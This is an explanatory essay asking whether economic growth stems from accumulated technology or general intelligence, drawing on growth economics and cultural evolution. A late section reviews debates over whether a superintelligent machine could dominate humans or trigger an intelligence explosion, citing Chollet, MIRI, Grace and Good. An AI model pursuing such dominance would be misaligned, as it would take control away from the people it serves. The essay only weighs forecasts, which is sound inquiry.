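# Accumulated Technology or General Intelligence: What Drives Long-Run Growth, and Could Machines Sustain It?

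## What long-run growth is and what the question asks

Long-run economic growth is the rise in output per person over decades and centuries, once booms and recessions have averaged out. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by population. People today produce far more per hour than people did 20,000 years ago, though their brains are much the same. Some writers credit the technology and know-how that societies have built up since then. Others credit general cognitive capacity, the ability of an individual mind to learn, reason and solve new problems, because minds invented the technology and keep improving it.

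The disagreement affects forecasts about machines. If growth comes mainly from the capacity to think, machines that think as well as people might sustain it by themselves, perhaps at a much faster rate. Abundant machine thinking may add less to growth than it seems if growth comes mainly from a stock of tools, methods and institutions that has built up slowly.

### The record

For most of history income per person hardly moved. The economist Bradford DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, gives these estimates for the world:

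| Year | Population (millions) | GDP per person (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 130 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 160 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 135 |
| 1000 | 265 | 165 |
| 1500 | 425 | 175 |
| 1800 | 900 | 250 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 850 |
| 1950 | 2,515 | 2,030 |

DeLong estimates that output per person grew perhaps 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, roughly 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the twentieth. With compounding, income takes about 460 years to double at 0.15 percent a year and 35 years at 2 percent.

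Estimates of past income levels are less certain than the overall pattern of growth. Comparing incomes across centuries requires anchoring the series to a benchmark year, and the choice of method biases the estimates for years before 1940, so Bolt and van Zanden (2024) compared three methods in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*. Their database, the standard one for this purpose, still shows the same pattern. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), there were pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after that date, and average income then rose by 1,271 percent, or nearly fourteenfold, by 2020.

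Technology can improve while incomes stay flat. In the table, population grows 180-fold between 5000 BC and 1800 while income per person does not quite double, so total output grows about 350-fold. The usual explanation is Malthusian. A better technique yields more food, so more children survive. More people then share the same land, each worker produces less, and income per person drifts back towards subsistence while the population stays larger. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) notes that nearly all models of the long stagnation rely on this mechanism, but he expresses a doubt about it because, until recently, people who needed more land could often spread out and find some.

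Important inventions also appeared without starting a lasting rise in incomes. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the popular background to that year's economics prize, describes innovations such as heavy ploughs, windmills and the printing press, but reports that income growth in Britain and Sweden was almost indiscernible from 1300 to 1700. Over the past 200 years, growth in both countries has averaged around 1.5 percent a year.

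Growth at the frontier, in the richest countries of the time, has since been oddly smooth. US GDP per person grew by an average of about 2 percent a year, from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Jones puts the rate at 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Income per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was already passing its old peak. Jones, quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), lists electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet, and remarks that apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. The economy may have needed all of them just to stay at 2 percent.

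Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, look at a longer span and see constant exponential growth as a recent anomaly. The growth rate jumped at the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot jump again from its current 2 percent.

### What the accounts can measure, and what they leave over

To ask where growth comes from, economists write down a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. A common form is

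Y = A M K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital (machines, buildings, roads) and L is labour. The exponent α, usually about one third, is the weight of capital. A is accumulated technology: the stock of tools, methods, know-how and institutions that one generation inherits and adds to. M covers anything else that makes the same inputs yield more or less. The product A × M is total factor productivity, or TFP. If TFP doubles, the same workers with the same machines produce twice as much. (The accounts draw the line in a slightly odd place. A lathe that a firm has bought counts as capital, while the knowledge of how to make lathes belongs to A.)

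Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 percent in a year and hours of work grow by 1 percent. With α at one third, capital contributes 1 percentage point of output growth and labour contributes two thirds of a point. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Robert Solow set out this method in 1957, and economists call the remainder the Solow residual.

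Moses Abramovitz (1956) had made a similar calculation a year earlier, in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, and the result surprised him. Between the 1870s and the decade around 1950, US output per person roughly quadrupled, while hours of work per person fell slightly and capital per person tripled. Weighting labor and capital by what each earned, he found that combined inputs per person had risen only about 14 percent, so output per unit of input must have risen by about 250 percent. With a different base year the increase was 175 percent, which still left most of the growth unexplained. He called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance". More recent data show a similar pattern. Jones attributes 80 percent of the growth in US business output per hour from 1948 to 2013 to TFP, or 2.0 of the 2.5 percent annual growth.

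The residual, which economists have often read as technology, also contains whatever the statisticians failed to measure, plus gains from moving workers and capital to better uses. TFP in Italy and Spain fell over two decades. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, takes worsening misallocation of resources to be the logical explanation, since people there cannot have lost the knowledge of how to make things. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, called the early residual a "grab-bag". The economist Edward Denison reduced the residual from 83 to 44 percent of the growth in US labour productivity between 1929 and 1982 by making separate estimates for education, larger markets and the move out of low-productivity farming.

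Abramovitz's deeper complaint was that adding up the contributions of capital, education and technology assumes that each works independently, and they don't. In his figures for 1855 to 1890, growing capital per hour accounts for two thirds of the growth in US labour productivity, and TFP grew by only 0.36 percent a year. Abramovitz thought technology mattered more than this suggests, because the inventions of the time could enter production only through a great deal of new equipment, so technical progress itself made the investment worthwhile. Capital was the immediate source of growth because it made each hour of work more productive, but the underlying driver of that growth in capital was at least partly technology. Growth accounting can be used to rank the immediate sources of growth, but not to identify what drives them.

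### Why ideas are different, and how fast they improve

The ideas within TFP, unlike ordinary inputs, are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not reduce another's. Paul Romer built his 1990 theory of growth on this property. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but someone has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it.

Jones explains the consequence with a thought experiment about copying. If a firm builds a second factory identical to the first, on identical land, with the same number of workers and machines, its output should double. The second factory needs its own land, labour and equipment, but it can use the same blueprint. So doubling the physical inputs alone doubles output, and doubling them while also improving the blueprint more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It also means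 that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person, because adding workers leaves less capital for each of them but doesn't reduce the ideas, such as calculus, that each can use.

What remains is to say how the stock grows. The idea production function does this:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- dA/dt is the amount by which technology improves per unit of time, say a year.
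- R is research input, the effective quantity of research effort. It depends on how many researchers there are and on how able each one is.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the improvement; if λ is one half, it raises the improvement by only about 41 percent.
- A is the technology that already exists.
- β (beta) is research difficulty: how quickly further improvements get harder to find as technology advances.
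- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. Jones's own version leaves it out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ A^(−β). If A is 1, R is 100 researchers, λ is 1 and δ is 0.0002, technology grows by 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02, or 2 percent a year. If A then doubles to 2 with the same 100 researchers, the new growth rate depends on β. If β is 0, growth stays at 2 percent. If β is 1, growth halves to 1 percent, and it takes 200 researchers to bring it back to 2 percent. If β is 3, growth drops to 0.25 percent, and it takes 800. Jones finds that US data are roughly consistent with a β of 3 when λ is 1. With any β above zero, steady growth requires research input to keep growing, which is the central claim of semi-endogenous growth models.

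Both sides of the dispute can accept this equation. Cognitive capacity enters through R, and the inheritance from earlier generations enters through A. The exponent on A, 1−β, is the net effect of two opposing forces. Better instruments and theories help researchers, but the easiest discoveries have already been made. A larger stock raises the absolute amount that a given research effort adds when β is below 1, and lowers it when β is above 1. It is not always clear whether a tool that does part of a researcher's job belongs in A or R. A microscope seems to belong in A, but a machine that forms hypotheses and plans experiments looks more like an addition to R, and much of the argument about AI is over whether it is one.

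### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In everyday use it means individual cognitive abilities, the kind IQ tests try to measure. In a broader sense it means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and individual cognitive abilities are only one part of that. A hospital can replace a hip, for example, but even the most brilliant surgeon couldn't do it without anaesthetics, steel, sterile rooms and colleagues who know things the surgeon doesn't.

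"Intelligence drives growth" is close to a tautology in the broad sense, since a society that can achieve more of its goals will usually be richer. In the narrow sense it is a substantial claim that could be false. Someone can confuse the two by observing that intelligence took humanity from caves to spacecraft (broad sense) and concluding that a machine with greater individual cognitive ability would quickly do the same (narrow sense). The conclusion might still be right, but it needs a further premise about how much of the broad ability comes from individual minds. Anyone who sees thinking as only one of many bottlenecks to growth will deny that premise. "General cognitive capacity" refers only to the narrow sense, for both humans and machines.

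### Three questions that sound like one

"What explains growth?" can mean "What makes work productive now?", "What makes technology improve?" or "Why did the rate of improvement change?", and these questions may have different answers.

A structural engineer with a laptop, analysis software, published steel strengths and a building code can check in a day whether the frame of a ten-storey building will stand. Suppose the same check takes her a hundred days with only pencil and paper. Her brain is the same in both cases, so the immediate source of the entire hundredfold gap in her output is the technology other people have accumulated.

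This does not mean her own ability accounts for one hundredth of the total, because tools and ability multiply each other, and a product has no unique division into shares. Someone who cannot follow mechanics at all would get no usable answer from the same laptop. The gain from adding more of one factor can also be limited by the other. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but has not made anyone 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which ones to invert.

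The software exists because mathematicians and engineers worked out the method and programmers turned it into code. Their reasoning is plausibly what made the technology improve, so technology can be the immediate source of the engineer's output while cognitive capacity is the underlying driver. The example is consistent with that reading but does not prove it. The people who wrote the software had calculus, programming languages and generations of test results to work with, and a defender of accumulated technology will say that this inheritance accounts for most of their achievement too. Settling the question would require cases in which ability varies while the inheritance stays fixed, or the reverse.

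Both sides have more trouble explaining changes in the rate of improvement. If people in 1900 had much the same innate ability as people in 1700, that ability may have been necessary for growth, but it cannot by itself explain why growth rose from a small fraction of 1 percent to 2 percent. The number of people, their schooling and their contact with one another did change. Saying that technology builds on itself is not enough either, because in the idea production function with β above zero, a growing stock of ideas slows proportional growth unless something else rises fast enough to offset it.

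Research input could have risen in that way. In several of the models Jones surveys, better technology supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 prize, points to a change in the knowledge itself. As the Nobel Prize background describes his work, inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that a technique worked but not why, so they had little to build on. Once scientists began to explain why techniques worked, each advance made the next one easier to find. In the equation, this might mean a higher δ or a lower β. Mokyr's explanation fits neither of the simple views very well, since it doesn't require people to be more intelligent and depends less on how much knowledge they inherit than on how the parts of that knowledge connect.

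## The case that accumulated technology explains human productivity

Anthropologists, rather than economists, have made the fullest case for accumulated technology, and they start by asking how humans came to live in so many places. Humans left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago as tropical foragers. By 5,000 years ago they lived in virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands, a far wider range than any other mammal's. Local genetic change explains only a small part of this spread. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Steven Pinker and others explain it by human intelligence. They argue that humans occupy a "cognitive niche" because they alone can reason about cause and effect well enough to improvise tools, traps and poisons wherever they go, and can share the results through language.

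Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. They think nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to live in even one habitat, and that people manage because they learn most of it from others. They doubt that a newcomer stranded on an Arctic beach in November could invent all the technology needed in time to survive. The Inuit of the central Arctic wore five layers of footwear, sewn with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They burned seal fat in carved stone lamps because there were no trees. They lashed woven sinew to the backs of their short bows, probably because they had no glue that would hold in the damp cold.

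### How techniques improve without a designer

Cumulative culture is the process that builds up technological knowledge. People improve techniques such as bow-making over generations by varying, selecting and retaining what others have learned, until the result is beyond what one person could invent.

The process needs variation, and there is plenty because no two bows are identical. Some differences are experiments, and others are mistakes in making the bow or copying the teacher. Learners then choose whom to copy. A boy sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. It is also thicker, tapers less and has its sinew plaited differently. The boy copies all three features, although only the plaiting makes a difference, so the better plaiting spreads without anyone knowing why it works. Because he starts from his uncle's design, the improvement outlives the uncle, and later experiments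 and accidents build on it. Learners can also combine features from different bows. Someone who copies the shape used by the best bowyer in his own community and the plaiting used by the best hunter in the next may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without anyone inventing anything.

Unless a design is the best possible, about half of all small random changes improve it, whereas a large random change helps only if it happens to be in the direction of the distant optimum. Making small changes to an inherited bow is therefore much easier than designing one from scratch.

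Boyd and colleagues describe a documented case from West Greenland, where hunters could not shoot from kayaks because the boat veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter called Jens Reimer fastened a partly submerged board to his stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied him anyway, making crude versions that they hid under the waterline out of embarrassment. These hidden boards kept the kayak steady enough for shooting, and fifty years of small improvements produced the modern keel. Reimer was deliberately trying to solve this problem, but the hunters who copied him found the working version by accident.

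Copying does not automatically make a population better adapted. Defenders of the cognitive niche treat it as an easy way to spread the effort of an invention over many people. Boyd and colleagues object that in evolutionary models this benefit disappears as copying spreads. While copiers are rare, they get good information without the effort of learning it themselves, so they multiply. Soon many of them are copying other copiers, and more of their information is out of date because it has passed through more people since someone last examined the environment. Copying spreads until the harm from outdated information offsets the effort saved, and at that point the population does no better than one without any copying.

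Culture has to add to the supply of good information as well as spread it. It can add information if people copy when a problem is hard and learn for themselves when it is easy, if small improvements carry over between generations, or if learners copy the successful. Copying the majority would not be enough. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that a better arrowhead would never spread among people who always did what most others did.

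### Explorers, cassava and bows

In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' supply of food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. Boyd records in *Culture: the Engine of Human Adaptation* that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and then completed the passage.

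Boyd and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment comparing intelligence with and without inherited local knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen's party numbered only seven and was much easier to feed, and lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men. Still, Franklin's crew had ordinary human intelligence and two years in which they had every reason to use it, and they did not work out what their neighbours knew.

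People can also fail to recover techniques that their own grandparents used. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed the older, knowledgeable people, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the community had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, which they remembered but could not make. The Polar Inuit evidently still wanted these tools, because they took them up at once when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and reintroduced them.

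The processing of cassava, a root crop also called manioc, suggests that people can benefit from a technique without understanding it. Bitter varieties contain cyanide. In his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the fibre and starch to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough cyanide would remain to do harm over years. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, note that the dangerous long-term doses are too small to taste. A cook who left out a step would save hours of work, notice nothing wrong and reasonably conclude that the step was useless, while slowly poisoning her family. Copying the whole method faithfully protects them.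 The Portuguese took cassava to Africa in the seventeenth century without the processing methods, and Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem there.

A community can therefore use an effective technique that no member fully understands. Boyd and colleagues give another example from Fiji, where women share taboos against eating toxic fish during pregnancy but offer quite different reasons for them. The cassava case is weaker evidence about how the technique began, because someone at the start may have noticed sick relatives and reasoned well.

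Jacob Harris and Brian Wood tested how well the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, understand the bows they make. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that they interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether a stronger pull or a greater distance between string and bow would make the arrow fly faster, slower or the same. They then compared the answers with engineers' knowledge of bows. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men understood no more than younger ones, and there was no sign of a few experts who knew much more than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than performance.

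So people can make an excellent bow, and teach others to make it, while only partly understanding why it works. But they do understand some of it, and the study tested people who make a finished design. They may understand less than the people who developed it. Harris thinks the two theories are compatible, because some parts of the technology seem to depend on causal understanding.

### When a population gains or loses a skill

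Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled selective copying mathematically. He wanted to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but the model applies to any skill people learn by copying.

Take N people who differ in their skill at, say, making fishing nets. Every learner in the next generation picks out the most skilled person and tries to copy them. Two numbers describe the outcome (Henrich's own symbols for them are α and β):

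- a is how far the typical learner falls short of the person copied. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
- b is how widely learners' results vary. If b is large, a few learners end up better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment.

Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. The curve peaks at a distance a below the skill of the person copied, and its average is 0.577b above the peak. The change in average skill over one generation then follows in four steps.

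1. If the present generation's skills follow such a curve with its peak at m, their average is m + 0.577b.
2. The best of N people drawn from that curve has, on average, a skill of m + b(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Learners copy that person, so the new curve peaks at a below this value, and the new average is m + b(0.577 + ln N) − a + 0.577b.
4. Subtracting the old average from the new one leaves

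change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many imperfect copies to choose the best from, so the variety of people's mistakes actually helps. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical population of

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

If a/b is 7, the exponent is 6.423 and N* is about 616. With fewer people than that learning from one another, the skill decays. Setting b to 1 gives these changes per generation for a skill with a = 7 and for a harder one with a = 9:

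| People learning from one another | Change when a = 7 | Change when a = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 616 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |

A community of 1,000 gets better at the easier skill but loses the harder one, which takes about 4,550 people to sustain. The decline can stop when people fall back on simpler tools that a small group can maintain. A community can lose skills this way without anyone becoming less intelligent.

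The idea production function cannot represent such losses, since dA/dt is never negative in it. Population size also has a weaker effect in Henrich's model, because each doubling adds the same 0.69b to the change per generation, whether from 500 to 1,000 or from 5 million to 10 million.

The figure of 616 only illustrates the formula, because Henrich did not measure a or b for any real tool. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would. The existence of a threshold is more robust than its exact value. The model still has a threshold when he replaces the Gumbel curve with another distribution, and when he lets people learn partly from their parents. Learning from parents slows the change in both directions but leaves the critical population the same.

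### The collective brain

In Henrich's formula, N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be larger than one village or tribe. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) extends the idea to modern innovation. A collective brain is a population whose size and connections determine how much it invents and retains. Muthukrishna and Henrich compare its members to neurons, because an innovation no more depends on a particular genius than a thought depends on a particular neuron. New ideas come from luck, from recombining existing ideas and from small improvements. They come faster when people have more contact, pass on knowledge more accurately and differ more in what they know. Muthukrishna advises a would-be innovator that "it's better to be social rather than smart" (LSE, *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter*, 2016).

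One piece of evidence is that people have often made the same invention or discovery independently. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, list calculus, the telephone, radio and natural selection, and infer that the ideas needed for each were already circulating. This is good evidence that no single genius was indispensable, but weaker evidence that ability in general doesn't matter. The people who arrived at calculus were few and extraordinarily able, and a society without anyone like them might not have put the existing ideas together.

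Henrich and Muthukrishna report a larger test by Winkler and colleagues, who combined US patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and this advantage was larger where residents had more varied surnames, a proxy for differences in background. People with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Because inventive people may move to lively places, the researchers also used differences in immigration that arose for unrelated reasons, such as famines abroad and railway routes.

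A population can be too closely connected, because an early solution can spread everywhere and improve so fast that rival solutions never catch up. Electric cars, for example, made up over a third of US car production in 1900 but largely disappeared for a century after the Model T arrived in 1908. But Henrich and Muthukrishna think most societies in history would have gained from more contact.

They also argue that accumulated technology raises individual ability. Earlier people invented counting systems, fractions and schooling, and someone who has them can solve problems that an equally gifted person without them cannot. Part of what an IQ test measures in a modern adult may therefore come from these inventions. In the growth equation, some of the ability included in research input R would then result from A.

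### What follows for a very intelligent machine

In debates about AI, several writers have used this history to dispute the idea that a machine more intelligent than any person would come to dominate humans.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. They credit the growth of human power to better knowledge and tools rather than to biology, which would make AI another such tool. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability: computation, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and missing knowledge, as in medical research. A very intelligent machine would easily beat people at chess, but there is a limit to how much better it could write, and in medicine it would still need facts that nobody has yet collected. Narayanan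 holds that most tasks are not like chess. Kapoor adds, in an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, applied the argument to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design successively better machines. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes the body, other people and culture. He argues that human intelligence resides largely in civilisation and that the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck. In his view, the same bottleneck would prevent a machine with a better brain from improving itself explosively. As evidence, he cites children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language or other human abilities.

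The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, answered him within days. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) compares the children to a visual cortex that develops badly without light. The cortex needs light because evolution could count on light being there, not because the environment stores the ability to see. The reply also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and within three days of playing itself was far better at Go than any human, even though human players could draw on centuries of study. This shows that a machine can sometimes rebuild accumulated knowledge from scratch, but Go has fixed rules and certain results, and a trial takes far less time than testing a medicine.

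Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made the point in 2022 by comparing a Stone Age genius with an average American today. The American has far more power, most of which comes from other people's intelligence, saved up and shared. Grace concludes that exceeding one person's intelligence is the wrong test of whether a machine would exceed humanity's power, because a machine could pass it and still be no match for billions of people who pool their knowledge and coordinate.

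In 2019 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, argued that a sudden jump in AI capability is less likely if humans became dominant by accumulating culture than if a small change in the brain made them dominant. A small change in the brain would suggest that a small change in software might have an equally sudden effect. Culture, by contrast, took tens of thousands of years to accumulate, and language models could already absorb it to some extent.

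These arguments are strongest against a machine that has to rely on its own reasoning, and much weaker against one trained on a large share of what humans have written, which starts with part of humanity's accumulated knowledge and can run as many copies. In its reply, MIRI makes a related objection to the word "individual", arguing that if a computer system pursues its goals coherently, it hardly matters whether people describe it as one agent or a hundred.

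### How much thinking does copying take?

Cumulative culture depends on learners who can recognise someone worth copying and reproduce what that person does. An advocate of general cognitive capacity will object that this is the rare and difficult part. If it took little thought, other species would have built up technologies too, yet chimpanzees raised among humans still have little or no cumulative culture. Muthukrishna and Henrich's simulations provide some support for the objection, because cumulative culture takes off in them only under narrow conditions. It requires accurate transmission, which depends partly on cognitive abilities such as understanding what someone else has in mind. It is also more likely if ancestors were already good at learning alone, because otherwise there would be little worth copying. *Not by transmission alone* criticises most researchers on cultural evolution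 for concentrating on copying and selection, and stresses that invention supplies the variation.

Henrich's formula is open to the same objection, because a and b depend on the learners as well as on the skill. If better memory or attention lowered a/b from 7 to 6, the critical population would fall from 616 to 227. This would do as much to preserve the skill as making the population 2.7 times larger. Henrich assumes that all human groups have equal cognitive ability, so his model can show that population size matters, but not that it matters more than ability.

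Boyd and colleagues reply that the necessary abilities are social and fairly modest. Learners have to tell successful hunters from unsuccessful ones, and need only a rough idea of which features of their equipment matter. Even infants, in an unfamiliar situation, look to a knowledgeable adult rather than to their own mothers. When children watch an adult open a puzzle box, they copy every step, including the obviously unnecessary ones. Chimpanzees mostly skip those steps and open the box more efficiently, but it is the children's habit that would preserve a method for making cassava safe.

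Proponents also compare species. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums, but none of them has spread across the world as humans have. Humans differ most sharply from their closest relatives in their ability to learn from others. Larger brains may be partly a result of culture, since a growing stock of useful knowledge favours brains that can store and organise it.

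This reply is persuasive against the idea that humans prospered by reasoning out each technique for themselves. It is a weaker argument against general cognitive capacity as the explanation, because that capacity includes the ability to learn, and a child who can learn boot-making, seal hunting and the behaviour of sea ice from other people has a very general ability to learn. Most of the detailed cases also come from foragers, whose techniques improved over generations with little theory behind them, whereas an engineer who calculates the load on a bridge before anyone builds it cannot get the answer by copying the most successful bridge.

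## The case that general cognitive capacity is the underlying driver

Foragers also reason, sometimes very well, and Pinker (2010) builds his case on this in *The cognitive niche*. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it could not explain human intelligence because ancestral humans had no use for abstract thought. Pinker replies that they used their reasoning to get food.

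Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve countermeasures over many generations. People can work out a trap or a way to remove a poison in their heads, then test and correct it within a lifetime, faster than their prey can evolve a defence.

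Pinker takes an example from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched Yanomamö hunters look for armadillos. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They lit a crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly with heavy smoke, and fanned the smoke inside. They sealed any exit where smoke came out with dirt, then listened at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it as far down the burrow as it would go and twirled it so the others could hear the knot underground. They dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker grants that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. The vine looks like improvisation, though the man may have seen someone do it before.

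Pinker's cognitive niche combines know-how with cooperation and language, and each makes the others more valuable. People keep their know-how when they share it, and language makes it easy to teach, so two people who trade it can each gain a lot and give up little. Pinker's account therefore allows for accumulated knowledge, but he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind.

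Pinker also explains how a mind that evolved for hunting could do physics. People reuse their reasoning about space and force for abstract subjects, as when they say that a meeting "went from" three to four o'clock. They treat the value of a variable as a position in space, and a cause as a push. Young children seem to do this spontaneously. One asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?" But Pinker admits that in most times and places people have not reasoned scientifically, and that students must set aside many of their intuitions to learn science. So even if the capacity is general, people need a lot of inherited teaching to use it for physics.

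### The argument in steps

As a claim about growth, the case runs like this.

1. Time is not enough. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, so chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a technology. They have not done it, even when raised among humans.
2. Technology does not invent or select itself. Someone has to make the unusual bow, notice that it shoots farther and decide to copy it.
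3. Technology is therefore the medium through which cognition acts. It multiplies what minds can achieve, but it improves only when minds improve it.

In the idea production function, dA/dt is zero whenever research input R is zero, however large the stock A may be.

The first step is well supported, but it leaves open whether the mental difference that mattered was reasoning, copying, sociability or some mixture. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the strongest non-technical defence of the cognitive view. Yudkowsky concedes that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and that any credit for the moon landing that goes to numbers or writing cannot also go to better brains. But he also considers the reply that communication would not have been enough, because chimpanzees would probably still not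 understand linear algebra in a million years even if skills could be transferred directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's.

The second step is true, in that a mind has to be involved, but that doesn't mean a better mind would have produced much faster progress. In the bow example, mistakes supplied much of the variation, and the boy needed only to see whose arrows went farther.

An opponent can reverse the third step, because minds without accumulated technology also achieve little, as Franklin's crew found. A defender of cognitive capacity therefore needs an asymmetry between minds and technology, and the obvious one is that minds created the technology, not the reverse.

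### Constant brains and changing growth

Constant innate ability cannot explain why growth sped up, but it could still drive growth, contrary to what people sometimes argue. If someone puts $1,000 under the mattress every year, the pile keeps growing, but its percentage growth falls. The annual $1,000 is 10 percent of the pile after ten years and 2 percent after fifty.

Old ideas help people find new ones, so technology can grow faster than it would if research added a fixed amount each year. How much faster depends on research difficulty, β. The table shows the idea production function's results with constant research input, a starting technology level of 1 and an initial growth rate of 2 percent a year.

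| β | Technology after 100 years | Annual growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 7.4 | 2% |
| −0.25 | 16 | 4% |

With unchanging minds, the stock still grows in every row, but its percentage growth rate rises only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes further proportional gains easier. The last row can't hold for long, because its formula reaches infinity in year 200. Jones's estimate of β for the modern United States is about 3, well above zero.

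A defender of cognitive capacity can be right that unchanged human brains are no evidence against minds as the source of all accumulated technology. A defender of accumulated technology can also be right that the acceleration in growth needed something else, such as more people, more schooling or the change in knowledge that Mokyr describes, which a forecast based on brainpower alone leaves out.

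Neither side can conclude anything about how much difference better brains would make. Nobody could learn what pure oxygen does by comparing ordinary fires, because they all burn in air with about the same share of oxygen. Yudkowsky raises a similar worry about extrapolating from economic history, because brains of essentially one design produced all known technological progress. People could invest the proceeds of agriculture, science and computing in almost anything except larger brains or faster neurons.

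### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, thought that machines would remove this restriction. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) already predicted an "explosion". The standard version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

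Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. His reason was that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more than the lizard, and a "baby Newton" only a small percentage more again. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He was badly wrong about the date, but that doesn't refute the argument. Because people would educate the machine, even Good's plan relies on what earlier generations of humans had learned.

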